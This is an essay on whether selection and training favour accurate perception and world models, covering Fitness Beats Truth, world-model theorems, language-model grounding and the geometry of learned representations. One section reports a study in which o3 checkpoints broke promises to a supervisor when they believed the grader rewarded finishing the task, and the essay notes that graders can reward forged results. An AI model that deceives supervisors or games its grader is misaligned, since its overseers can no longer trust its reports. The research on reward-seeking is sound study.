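where |X| is the number of sensory states. This is 50% for 5 sensory states, 78% for 10 and 98% for 100.

An animal that always chooses the option with the highest average payoff cannot do worse, on average, than one that chooses differently with the same information. That part of the result is sound, but the bound is more doubtful. Prakash and colleagues derive it by counting the ways in which both strategies could favour the same option, as if the two choices were unrelated, although both depend on the same fitness values. If each sensory state has only one possible cause, the most probable state of the world is certain and the strategies always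 agree, however many sensory states there are. So the bound cannot hold for every perceptual system.

Here "Truth" also has the unusual meaning of acting as if the most probable state of the world were certain. When detector B comes on, the chance of a hawk is only 27%, so a vole with the Truth strategy would act as if there were no hawk. It would never run, and would lose 10 units on average. A vole with the Fitness-only strategy would run, which is the better choice because a 27% chance of a hawk is well worth avoiding.

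The Fitness-only animal needs accurate probabilities to do this. If we swapped its probabilities for red and green, it would choose red and average 5 instead of 6.6. The theorem therefore shows that selection works against animals that throw away information about the world. It doesn't support Plantinga or anyone else who thinks accuracy makes no difference to selection.

A supporter of the interface theory could answer that the animal does not have to represent foods at all. It could inherit just two numbers, 6.6 for green and 5 for red, set by natural selection without any calculation by the animal. That would be enough if the animal had a single need that never changed. But suppose it has had its fill of whatever makes food 1 so nourishing, so food 1 is now worth nothing to it. Green is then worth 2.6 on average and red about 3.5, but an animal with only the two stored numbers will go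 on choosing green. To switch to red, it needs to know how likely each food is given each colour.

Prakash and colleagues say that their theorem also covers fitness values that change over time, because at any moment both strategies face the same values. This is correct if the Fitness-only animal recalculates its averages after each change. But an animal that recalculates has to keep track of the foods as well as their payoffs.

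### When the world changes

Hoffman and others had earlier used simulations to compare ways of perceiving a single resource. Angelucci, Fano and colleagues (2023), in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception?*, describe a typical one. The amount of the resource ranges from 1 to 100, and an animal benefits most from an amount near 50. Each animal can see only three colours. Some see one colour for small amounts, another for medium amounts and a third for large amounts. Others see colours that depend on the benefit, so very small and very large amounts look the same to them, and these animals outcompete the first group.

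Angelucci and colleagues reply with an example about sparrows and worms. Suppose the worms evolve to be smaller, so a sparrow needs more of them for a good meal. If the colours a sparrow sees indicate benefits rather than amounts, the patches with the old ideal number of worms still look best to it, and selection may take many generations to change its vision. A sparrow that sees roughly how many worms there are, and how big they are, can move to a better patch. In the researchers' model, two resources fluctuate slightly out of step. The animals that see benefits do better at first, but those that see amounts overtake them as conditions change.

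The example omits that the second sparrow also needs a way to learn that more worms now make a good meal. It cannot learn this just by seeing the number of worms, but it can learn it from its own meals. The first sparrow cannot learn it that way because it cannot tell apart the patches it would need to compare.

Angelucci and colleagues also mention an objection based on homeostasis, the way a body keeps conditions such as its salt level within limits. If too little salt and too much salt look the same to an animal, it can tell that something is wrong but not whether it needs more salt or less.

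### Several goals and one way of seeing

Even in a world that stays the same, an animal's needs change from hour to hour. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, argue that these changing needs are enough to favour accurate perception, provided the animal perceives things the same way whatever it wants. Their example is a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty pools, but whose food lives mostly in fresh water.

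The table extends their example with invented payoffs and a third need, to rid itself of a skin fungus that salt kills.

| Pool | Payoff for eggs | Payoff for food | Payoff for killing the fungus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Slightly salty | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Salty | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Very salty | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Suppose a frog can see only two colours. It chooses the colour with the better average payoff for its present goal, then picks a pool of that colour at random. One frog has eyes tuned to egg-laying, so it sees the two middle pools as green and the fresh and very salty pools as red. Another has eyes tuned to salinity, so it sees the two fresher pools as red and the two saltier ones as green.

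| Goals | Total payoff with eyes tuned to eggs | Total payoff with eyes tuned to salinity |
|---|---|---|
| Eggs | 2 | 1 |
| Eggs and food | 4 | 4 |
| Eggs, food and fungus | 6 | 7 |

The frog tuned to laying eggs is best at laying them, but it confuses fresh water with very salty water, and this confusion harms it more as it acquires other goals.

Berke and colleagues tested the idea on a larger scale. In their simulations, a resource came in 11 amounts, and each agent saw every amount as either red or green. They counted an agent's perception as veridical, or accurate, if each colour covered an unbroken range, such as red for 1 to 5 and green for 6 to 11. Only about 1% of the 2,048 possible colourings meet this condition.

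Each simulation began with 1,000 agents whose perception was random. In every generation, each agent made 100 choices, and before each choice the program drew a goal at random from a fixed set. A goal was a payoff for each of the 11 amounts, and no goal made more of the resource always better or always worse. The agents knew the current goal but could not change how they saw the amounts. Those with higher total payoffs had more offspring, and each colour in an offspring's perception had a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching. Berke and colleagues ran each simulation for 1,500 generations, and ran 1,000 simulations for each number of goals.

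| Number of goals in the set | Simulations in which the most common perception was veridical |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | More than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

With one goal, the result agrees with Hoffman's. Most of the 8% arose by accident, when the best amounts happened to lie near one end of the scale. With 2,000 goals, 82% of the agents in the final generation split the scale as evenly as possible, into five amounts and six.

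A frog may not have two hundred goals, but many of these randomly generated goals were nearly the same. In simulations with two goals, Berke and colleagues varied how much the goals' payoffs overlapped. Veridical perception won about 10% of the time when the overlap was almost complete, 91% of the time when it was about a half, and every time when it was about a tenth. So the outcome depends on how different the goals are as well as how many there are.

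The result depends on perception staying the same when goals change. Berke and colleagues cite visual illusions as evidence that it does, since two lines can still look unequal to someone who has just measured them and found them equal, though they accept that the issue is controversial. But a frog that could switch between the two ways of seeing pools would not be a good example of an interface that hides the world, because its eyes would have to pick up enough information to tell all four pools apart.

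Berke and colleagues also set a low standard for accuracy. An agent that divides 11 amounts into two ranges knows very little about them, and the program gave each agent the correct payoffs for its current goal. Their simulations show that selection can favour representations that preserve order, a simple structural correspondence, but not that it favours a detailed representation of the world.

Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, works out mathematically which distinctions selection should preserve. His agents also have one fixed way of perceiving, and have to estimate the payoff of each state of the world for many tasks. The cost of perceiving two states as the same depends on the average of

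(payoff of one state − payoff of the other)²

over all the tasks, with more weight on those that matter more. For the frog with three equally important goals, this average is 10.7 for fresh and very salty pools, but only 2.7 for any two neighbouring pools. Confusing the extremes is therefore four times as costly as confusing neighbours. If the frog had only eggs to think about, confusing the extremes would cost it nothing.

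Dalla Riva calls the outcome ecological veridicality. Within the limits of an animal's perceptual capacity, selection favours distinguishing states that differ for some task the animal faces, while other distinctions can be lost. On this account, Fitness Beats Truth is compatible with the simulations by Berke and colleagues, because it concerns a single task and the simulations concern many.

Supporters of the interface theory have a more general argument. Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020), in *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, prove that a payoff function chosen at random will almost never preserve the structure of the world if there are many states. For example, with 11 amounts of a resource and 11 possible payoffs, only about one payoff function in 800,000 never falls as the amount rises. *Interfacing consciousness* draws on this work to conclude that when someone sees an apple, the chance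 that an apple exists independently of how she observes it is almost certainly zero.

That conclusion does not follow, because the calculation treats every payoff function as equally likely, including those that jump up and down at random from one amount to the next. Berke and colleagues point out that if payoffs were like that, perceiving the amount would be useless. Even when no single payoff function preserves the order of the amounts, several together can favour an animal whose perceptions preserve it. For instance, none of the frog's needs requires it to see fresh and slightly salty pools as alike, but a frog that sees them that way does best overall.

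### What long tasks require

So far the animals have made one choice at a time, but many tasks take several steps, and an animal or robot has to anticipate where each one leads. It might still manage without an internal model of its surroundings. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, since a robot can keep looking at it. Richens, Abel and colleagues prove in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that this has a limit. If an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, anyone who knows how it would act can work out an accurate model of its environment.

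By a model they mean an estimate of the transition probabilities, P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. They assume that:

- the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in;
- the agent can get from any state to any other;
- the transition probabilities never change;
- there are at least two actions, and the agent always acts in the same way given the same goal and the same history.

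A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. The number of subgoals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy, which is the full set of its choices for every goal and history, then fixes an estimate of each transition probability P with an error of at most

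√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Suppose a transition has a probability of 0.5 and the agent has a failure rate of 0.1 for goals up to depth 51. The error is then at most √(0.5/45), or about 0.105. If the agent has the same failure rate for goals up to depth 201, the error is at most 0.053. Even with a failure rate of 0.9, the error is at most 0.105 if that rate holds for goals up to depth 451.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Imagine a robot at a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes. Someone gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. It can turn left, push the door 20 times, and succeed if the door opens at most *r* times. Or it can turn right, push the door 20 times, and succeed if the door opens more than *r* times. The robot cannot make the door less sticky, so the best it can do is bet on the more likely outcome.

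If *r* is 13, the chance that the door opens at most 13 times is 39%, so a good robot turns right. If *r* is 14, the chance that it opens at most 14 times is 58%, so a good robot turns left. We can infer a probability of 0.7 from the switch at 14 out of 20. A less competent robot might switch a little too early or too late, so the estimate has an error.

Rare events are an exception. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 at depth 51 gives an error of up to 0.021, more than twice the probability, so the agent could act as if the event never happened. As with the frog, success requires accuracy only about things that affect success.

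Richens and colleagues also tried a version of their method on agents they had trained in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. But the method still produced more accurate models from agents that could handle deeper goals on average, and the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, as the bound would suggest.

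By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent may reveal nothing about any given transition probability if its goals all concern the next step. Suppose a robot only ever wants the door to be open a moment from now. It needs to know whether pushing or pulling works better, but not how well either works. It will push if pushing works 70% of the time and pulling 20%, and it will also push if pushing works 30% of the time and pulling 5%.

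An agent must learn more to handle a varied environment than to handle varied goals. Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with an earlier one, in which Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent that can adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned what causes what. Suppose a lamp and a fan always come on together. A robot with many goals can succeed by knowing this. But if someone might cut a wire, the robot also needs to know whether the lamp's circuit powers the fan or the other way round.

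### Randomness and hidden states

Real agents sometimes act at random, and they rarely see everything around them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. For agents that may act at random, the extended theorem requires a failure rate below one half. Otherwise, a robot could qualify by tossing a coin to decide every bet about the door. It would win half the time, which is at least half as often as the best possible robot, but its choices would carry no information about the door. The error bound is also looser, allowing an error of up to 0.19 when the transition probability is 0.5, the failure rate is 0.1 and the depth is 51.

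Cifuentes also shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough, with each goal offering a choice between only two sequences of subgoals. For agents that do not act at random, the error then shrinks in proportion to (log *n*)/*n*, faster than in the original theorem.

Cifuentes's result about hidden states applies even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that it never knows where it is. He explains that the goals in the proof have no time limit, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the door as often as it needs to. It only has to place its bet correctly at the start, and it may achieve the goal without knowing that it has. The result would fail if the goals concerned only what the agent can observe, because an agent for which everything looks the same could then be perfect without knowing anything about the transition probabilities. Cifuentes adds that it might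 also fail if the agent had to be quick. We can therefore infer little about animals from this extension, since they have limited time and usually need to notice when they have found food.

### A model that may not be inside the agent

If selection or training rewards success at long and varied tasks, it will tend to preserve agents whose behaviour fits the environment closely, because that fit helps them succeed. If damp makes the door open on only 30% of pushes, a robot that has not learned this will still turn right when *r* is 13, and will almost always lose the bet.

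It is less clear that such an agent contains a representation of the door. Richens and colleagues criticise, on similar grounds, a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who argued that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. They object that the theorem counts any fixed policy as a model, even one that prescribes the same action in every state. Their own theorem yields a set of numbers that predict what will happen next, which is much more like a model.

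But we get those numbers by comparing the agent's answers to many different bets, and the agent may never compare them. A robot might have no picture of the building, only a huge table that lists what to do for each goal and history. If one entry is to turn right when *r* is 13 and another is to turn left when *r* is 14, we can work out that the door opens about 70% of the time. Yet no part of the robot stands for that number, and nothing in the robot uses it. The table is like the ticket machine with a stored list of fares, which Shea does not count as a map.

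Richens and colleagues accept that they have not shown that an agent uses its model, for planning or anything else. But they say the model must be encoded in the internal activity of any sufficiently capable agent, since this activity determines the policy. That is true if "encoded" means only that someone could calculate the model from the activity, but someone could also calculate it from the table.

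Such a table would be impossible to build for any but the simplest environments. Cifuentes calculates that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so even the number of digits needed to write that number grows exponentially. An agent with limited memory would do better to store one fact about the door and work out each bet from it. This is a good reason to expect capable agents to have internal maps, but it depends on limits on memory and learning that are not part of the theorem. To find out whether a particular robot stores such a fact, researchers would have to look inside it for a state that corresponds to the door's stickiness, change that state, and see whether the robot's bets all shift to match.

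## What training selects in a language model and why its states resemble maps

If a robot misjudges a sticky door, the door stays shut, and that failure can correct the robot. A language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, is not corrected by physical objects in this way. In the first stage of its training it receives only text, and the training changes it according to how well it continues that text. Training can favour accuracy about the world only if the world affects the text or the feedback that people and programs later give on the model's answers.

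### How gradient descent changes a model

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of adjustable numbers that determine how strongly its units affect one another. In pre-training, the first stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The loss measures how bad the prediction was, and is usually −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. It is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* falls.

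Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if each weight alone went up slightly, and then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − step size × (change in loss per unit change in weight)

A tiny model might have a single weight *w* and only two ways to continue "The capital of Poland is". It gives "Warsaw" a probability of *p* = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ) and "Kraków" the rest. If *w* starts at 0, each city has a probability of 50%. If the next word in the text is "Warsaw", the slope of the loss is *p* − 1, or −0.5, so with a step size of 1 the weight rises to 0.5. This raises the probability of "Warsaw" to 62% and lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.47.

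Now suppose that a fraction *q* of all texts continue with "Warsaw" and the others with "Kraków". The average slope is

*q*(*p* − 1) + (1 − *q*)*p* = *p* − *q*

so the weight settles where *p* equals *q*. If 95% of texts have "Warsaw", the model ends up giving it a probability of 95%.

Gradient descent resembles natural selection in that dispositions persist according to their effects. But natural selection needs a population of variants, some of which leave more descendants than others. Gradient descent has only one model, and it calculates the effects of small changes without trying them out. Each slope measures how the loss responds to a change in one weight with the others held fixed, which is the effect of an intervention in Woodward's sense. In a population, a useless gene can spread because it lies next to a useful one on a chromosome, but a weight that makes no difference to the loss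 has a slope of zero, so the loss contributes nothing to its updates.

Reinforcing one successful behaviour can still strengthen others, because a single weight affects many behaviours. A change that makes "Warsaw" more likely after "Poland" may also make it more likely after "Hungary", at least until training on texts about Hungary makes it less likely again.

Reinforcement learning, which usually comes after pre-training, is closer to selection among variants. In one common method, the model produces several answers to the same question and a grader scores them. Gradient descent makes the answers that scored above the average more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight answers are right and score 1, while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25, so each right answer gets an upward push of 0.75 and each wrong one a downward push of 0.25. The answers are the variants, and the model's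 tendency to give answers like them is what persists.

None of these calculations has a term for truth. The slope in the tiny model depends on *p* and *q*, not on which city is Poland's capital. Once the text and the current weights are fixed, the world makes no further difference to how the weights change. But *q* is 95% mainly because Warsaw is the capital and people write about it as the capital. The world can therefore affect the weights through the text, much as the light affected the rat's wiring through the times when pressing brought food. How closely the weights fit the world depends on how closely the text or the scores fit it.

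### The capital that moves

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a model with access only to text cannot learn how words relate to the things they stand for. They imagined two English speakers on separate desert islands who send each other messages along an underwater cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. Its replies about coconuts may be sensible, but it has never encountered a coconut. Bender and Koller concluded that it would not understand what the messages mean.

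Some researchers have replied that the octopus, or a language model, could have internal states whose relations mirror relations among real things. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) accepts that such correspondences exist but does not think they are enough to give the states content about the world. Following Shea, he requires that the model also exploit them, meaning that its success depends on how close the match is. This requirement raises the octopus problem in a new form, because it is unclear how coconuts could matter to the success of something that only turns text into text.

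What training selects in a language model depends on how we describe the model's task. If a model responds to "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris", we can say that it answered correctly, which depends on France, or that it produced the likeliest next token, which depends only on what people write. Williams separates these descriptions by supposing that Poland officially moves its capital to Kraków, but the news has not spread, most people still write "Warsaw", and nobody retrains the model. Answering "Warsaw" is now a failure if the model's task is to name the capital, but still a success if its task is to predict text.

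To decide between them, Williams looks at how the model was trained, on the principle that success is whatever stabilised the system's behaviour in the past. In pre-training, a match between the predicted token and the actual one stabilised the model's behaviour. True continuations are often likely, but when the most likely continuation is false, the loss does not reflect that. So the task of a model with only pre-training is to predict text.

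Most chatbots also go through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a separate network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores serve as the reward. The raters may have instructions to favour honest as well as helpful answers. Williams argues that such training selects against false answers because they are false, and so can give the model the task of answering truthfully.

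His example also helps compare other kinds of feedback. Some models get rewards for answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem, and others for completing a task in an environment. Suppose each model below says "Warsaw" after the move, and the last one has to deliver a parcel to the Polish parliament, which has also moved.

| Training | What the feedback depends on | What happens to the tendency to say "Warsaw" |
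|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next token | The next token in the text | It grows stronger, because people still write "Warsaw" |
| Human preferences | Which answer the raters prefer | It grows stronger if the raters have not heard the news |
| Checked answers | A stored answer or an automatic test | It grows stronger until someone corrects the stored answer |
| Completed tasks | Whether the parcel arrives, as far as the grader can tell | It grows weaker, because the parcel goes to the wrong city |

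The table shows a weakness in Williams's contrast. Raters reward what they believe to be true, so the facts affect the reward only through the raters' beliefs. Suppose raters know the right answer to 90 of 100 questions and share a popular misconception about the other ten. They would reward a model that has learned the facts on 90 questions and a model that has learned their opinions on all 100. Training on their preferences would favour accuracy on most questions and discourage it on ten.

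Human ratings still link training to the facts more closely than next-token prediction does. A rater can look up the answer to a question that most people get wrong, and her rating will then make the model less likely to repeat the common mistake. Human preferences and written text therefore differ less in kind than Williams suggests, and more in how often someone checks the facts.

Williams also allows that a model trained only on text might represent the world as a step towards predicting text. To continue a passage in the style of someone with poor geography, a model could start from the actual capitals and then adjust its answer away from the truth. Or it could rely on statistical links between country and city names without representing capitals at all. He proposes to distinguish these possibilities using countries such as Nigeria, whose name may appear more often with Lagos than with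 its capital, Abuja. Researchers would bring a model's internal geometry closer either to the facts or to the word statistics and see which change improved its predictions more.

### Grounding through other people's words

Williams doubts that another reply to the octopus example will work. The reply is that a model's states carry information about coconuts because the word "coconut" does. But people often use the word when no coconut is nearby, and they constantly write about absent, past and imaginary things.

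Coelho Mollo and Millière (*The Vector Grounding Problem*, 2023) think that information can survive this. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it because they learned of it from others who learned of it from physicists. A model trained on human writing is one more link in such a chain. This is a good answer to the worry about absent coconuts. A person's writing the word "Warsaw" is little evidence that she is there, but thousands of sentences calling Warsaw the capital of Poland are strong evidence that it is.

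The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it stands for. The representation must carry information about that thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. The second condition, a form of teleosemantics, leads to the same conclusion that Williams reached. A model's immediate function is to predict tokens, but fine-tuning for factual accuracy can give it a further function, and whether it fulfils that function depends on the facts. States that help the model give true answers then persist because they carry information about the world.

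They suggest more tentatively that predicting text could be enough in domains with strict rules. Researchers trained a network only on written records of moves in the board game Othello, and its internal states came to track the positions of the pieces. Nothing like the Kraków case can arise here, which strengthens the example. The rules and the list of legal moves together determine the board, so the record cannot stay the same while the board changes. A model that gets the board wrong will eventually predict an illegal move, and its loss will rise.

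On this account, cameras and robot bodies matter less than people often assume. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The recordings contain far more detail than text does, but the network still learns only from records of people's contact with the world. Attaching a language model to a robot arm does not ground its states either if the arm's successes and failures never change them. In a recent post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast this with newer robot models, which learn from whether their actions succeed (in the table's example, whether the parcel arrives), so that training rewards internal states that help to choose successful actions.

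They also warn that if a model's states have content, that content may not match any human concept. A state that helped the model earn high scores might represent something we have no word for.

Other philosophers reject the whole approach. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, holds that grounding is something living organisms achieve through encounters with a world that matters to them. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, distinguishes a statistical encoding, which compresses regularities in data, from a representation, whose use depends on what it is about and which can be wrong by the system's own standards. A language model clearly has statistical encodings, but Wu leaves open whether it also has representations. Both views concern whether a fit between a model's states and the world counts as representation, not whether the fit helps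 the model in training. On Wu's view, the answer depends partly on how the rest of the model uses those states.

### When the reward favours pleasing the grader

Fine-tuning for truth works only as well as the grader recognises truth. A model could do well by learning what is true or by learning what the grader will accept, and its answers will be the same as long as these agree. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed about their graders to distinguish these cases.

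They worked with saved copies of OpenAI's o3, a language model, from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They made two versions of each copy by training it further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, with a different set for each version. In one set, the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, while the other set reversed these preferences. The researchers avoided describing how AI models behave, so that a model could not simply imitate what it had read. They then gave each version a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

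| Stage of training | Broken promises when the grader supposedly rewards finishing the task | Broken promises when the grader supposedly rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later model's behavior therefore depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. Both versions of the earlier model broke promises much less often than before the extra training. Højmark and colleagues suspect the documents drew attention to honesty in general. That would lower both figures in each row, so the difference between them is a better measure than either alone.

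The later model might also just be more easily swayed by documents. To check this, the researchers set up conflicts between authorities over arbitrary matters of coding style, such as whether to write single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models sided with the grader more as the original training went on. When the conflict was instead between users, OpenAI's leaders and a fictional European law, their choices changed comparatively little. This is good evidence that the reinforcement learning made the models more sensitive to graders in particular, although the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others and comes from a single training run.

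Accuracy still matters in this training, because a model that aims for reward needs to be right about what its grader checks. The invented documents gave the models false beliefs about the grader, and the models acted on those beliefs, like the mice that returned to a place where they had never had a reward. In ordinary training, a model with such false beliefs would tend to score worse, and Højmark and colleagues expect further training to reduce these mistakes. So reinforcement learning can favour accurate internal states about the grader while also favouring false statements to a supervisor.

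This creates a difficulty for Williams and for Coelho Mollo and Millière. If a model's task is whatever explains why its dispositions persisted, then the task may be to produce answers that raters approve of rather than true answers. Approval plays the role that nutrition played for the frog, because a false answer that raters liked would have strengthened the same dispositions, and truth helped only when it led to approval. This favours describing the task as producing approved answers, at least where raters did not check the facts.

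Basing the reward on a completed task narrows the gap but does not close it. A grader that checks only for a delivery receipt can reward a forged one. The delivery itself can shape the model only if the grader can tell a delivered parcel from a missing one.

### Reading places and dates from activations

Language models trained only to predict the next token develop internal states that resemble maps. The best-known evidence comes from Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, which first appeared in 2023. They took existing models, mainly from Meta's Llama 2 family, and fed them the names of places around the world, in the United States and in New York City. They also used news headlines and the names of historical figures and works of art and entertainment.

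For each name, Gurnee and Tegmark recorded the activations in a layer of the model and trained a linear probe to predict the latitude and longitude, or the date. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results. It can do little computation, so if it predicts well, the activations must already contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. They tested the probes on names left out of the training, and the predicted places formed a recognisable map of the world.

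Other researchers have found that, inside language models, the months of the year lie roughly on a circle in the correct order, and years lie along a curved line. These are structural correspondences, since nearby points stand for nearby places or times. But a probe is a tool that researchers apply to the model, so its success does not show that anything in the model uses the arrangement. It also does not explain how training on text could have produced a map.

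### Why the months form a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found that the same shapes appear in much simpler systems. A word embedding model such as word2vec gives each word a fixed list of numbers, called a vector, and learns only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. For words *i* and *j*, let Pᵢ and Pⱼ be how often each word occurs, and let Pᵢⱼ be how often they occur together. The quantity that matters is approximately

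Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)]

This is 0 if the two words appear together as often as chance would predict, 1 if they appear together three times as often as that, and −1 if they appear together a third as often. Training gives the words vectors whose dot products come close to these values. The dot product of (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*) is *ac* + *bd*.

A made-up example with the four seasons shows how this can produce a circle. Suppose that the name of each season appears near itself three times as often as chance would predict, near the names of the seasons before and after it exactly as often as chance, and near the name of the opposite season a third as often. The dot products then have to be 1, 0 and −1, and these vectors provide them:

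- spring: (1, 0)
- summer: (0, 1)
- autumn: (−1, 0)
- winter: (0, −1)

The four points lie on a circle in the order of the year, although the model received nothing but counts of word pairs.

The counts in this example depend only on how far apart two seasons are, and not on which two they are. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry. In Wikipedia it holds approximately for months, so that January and February appear together about as often as any other two neighbours. They prove that when the symmetry is exact and the vectors are long enough, the vectors consist of waves. If we number the months from *m* = 0 for January to *m* = 11 for December, then up to a constant each month's vector is

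(*a*₁ cos 30°*m*, *a*₁ sin 30°*m*, *a*₂ cos 60°*m*, *a*₂ sin 60°*m*, …)

The first two numbers place the months on a circle at intervals of 30 degrees. The next two go round a smaller circle twice a year, and later ones go round faster still. When co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance, the size of each wave is approximately given by

*aₙ*² = 2σ / (1 + σ²π²*n*²)

where σ measures how slowly it falls off, in units of half a year. If σ is 0.5, or three months, the second circle has a little over half the radius of the first. The slowest wave is always the largest, so a plot of the two main directions shows a simple circle.

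Timelines and maps work in a similar way. Historical years do not repeat, so their waves form an open curve instead of a loop. For places, the waves run across a map in two dimensions. A very slow wave from east to west gives a rough longitude, and faster waves make it more exact. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, so it can combine these waves to approximate a coordinate. In the idealised case that Karkada and colleagues analyse, the bound on the squared error roughly halves when the probe uses twice as many waves on a timeline, or four times as many on a map.

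American states are not evenly spaced, so no simple formula applies to them. Karkada and colleagues instead calculated the patterns that would result if the co-occurrence of two states depended only on the distance between their centres. These patterns vary gradually across the country, and the researchers found similar ones in word embeddings and in a large language model.

### What survives when the months never meet

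Since pairs of months produce the circle in this theory, removing those pairs might be expected to destroy it. Karkada and colleagues deleted all the co-occurrences of two months from their Wikipedia statistics, as if nobody had ever mentioned two months together. With vectors of 1,000 numbers for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order. (They left May out of the plot. It is an awkward word to place because it is also a verb.)

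The explanation is that many other words vary with the seasons too. Suppose that, in one half of the year, writers use both "December" and "ski" 50% more often than average, and in the other half 50% less often. Even if the words have no other connection, the chance of finding them together is

½(1.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 1.25

times what it would be if neither varied. For "July" and "ski", with opposite patterns, it is

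½(0.5 × 1.5 + 1.5 × 0.5) = 0.75

times as large. "December" and "January" both go with "ski" and not with "beach", so their vectors end up close together even if the two months never share a sentence.

Karkada and colleagues treat the time of year as a latent variable, one that is absent from the data but influences many things in it. They prove that if each word's frequency rises and falls around its own peak in the year, the co-occurrence of any two such words depends only on how far apart their peaks are. The symmetry they had earlier assumed therefore follows from the seasons. Only 144 of the 625 million entries in a table of 25,000 words by 25,000 pair one month with another, so deleting those entries hardly disturbs a pattern that many other words share. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order of the months, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen",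 which are not seasonal, did not restore it.

The proofs are about word embeddings, but large language models also use context. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the arrangement of months in the model's activations becomes more circular through the layers. The model is therefore using more than fixed word statistics, although the resulting shape is the one those statistics predict.

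### Chords and stars

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory beyond circles to any symmetry that can be described as a group, which is a set of reversible changes that can follow one another. Examples of such changes are moving every month forward by one and rotating a sphere. If the co-occurrence statistics stay the same under all the changes in a group, the group determines which wave-like patterns can make up the vectors, and the text determines only how large each pattern is.

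They tested this on the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. They averaged the table of chord co-occurrences over two changes: shifting all the notes up or down by the same amount, and turning chords upside down, which swaps major and minor. This reduced the table to 19 independent numbers, which still account for 82% of its variation. The theory predicts that the chords lie on interleaved circles. The largest is the circle of fifths, which musicians have long used to show which keys are closely related. The predicted and actual positions agreed almost perfectly.

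The other new case is the night sky. Earlier work had found that language models represent 188 stars and constellations as if on a sphere. If the co-occurrence of two objects depended only on the angle between them, the theory would predict a sphere and finer patterns, called spherical harmonics, that correspond to the faster waves. Storan and colleagues found these patterns in the expected order in five of seven language models.

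They also looked for the sphere in books. A 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia showed no relation between the positions of stars and the co-occurrence of their names, perhaps because many of the names have other meanings. Four guides to observing the sky, totalling 131,000 words and other tokens, did show one. But the researchers chose those four from 24 books because the co-occurrences in them correlated with the true positions, which weakens the evidence. About one book in 24 would pass their threshold by chance. The choice does not guarantee a sphere, as they point out, but it makes one more likely.

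The theory applies only to families of words whose statistics have such a symmetry, and Storan and colleagues accept that much of language may lack this symmetry. For these families, the theory predicts the arrangement in detail from simple counts.

### A map of the text or a map of the world

One could conclude from these results that language models map only how people use words, not the world. Williams anticipated this possibility. If a model's states correspond to the statistics of text, and those statistics correspond to the world, the states will also correspond to the world, but perhaps only as a side effect. Since even word2vec arranges the months in a circle, finding that circle in a large language model is poor evidence of anything more sophisticated.

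However, the origin of a map does not determine what it is a map of. A mapmaker who never leaves home can draw a coastline from sailors' reports. Her map is still of the coast, not the reports, so it is wrong if all the sailors were wrong about a bay. The comparison is stronger because the text has a latent variable, the seasons, which affect when people ski, swim and write about it. So many words are affected by the seasons that the circle of months remains even when every direct comparison between months is removed. A model that recovers the order of the months from "ski" and "beach" has learned a pattern that the seasons produced in the text.

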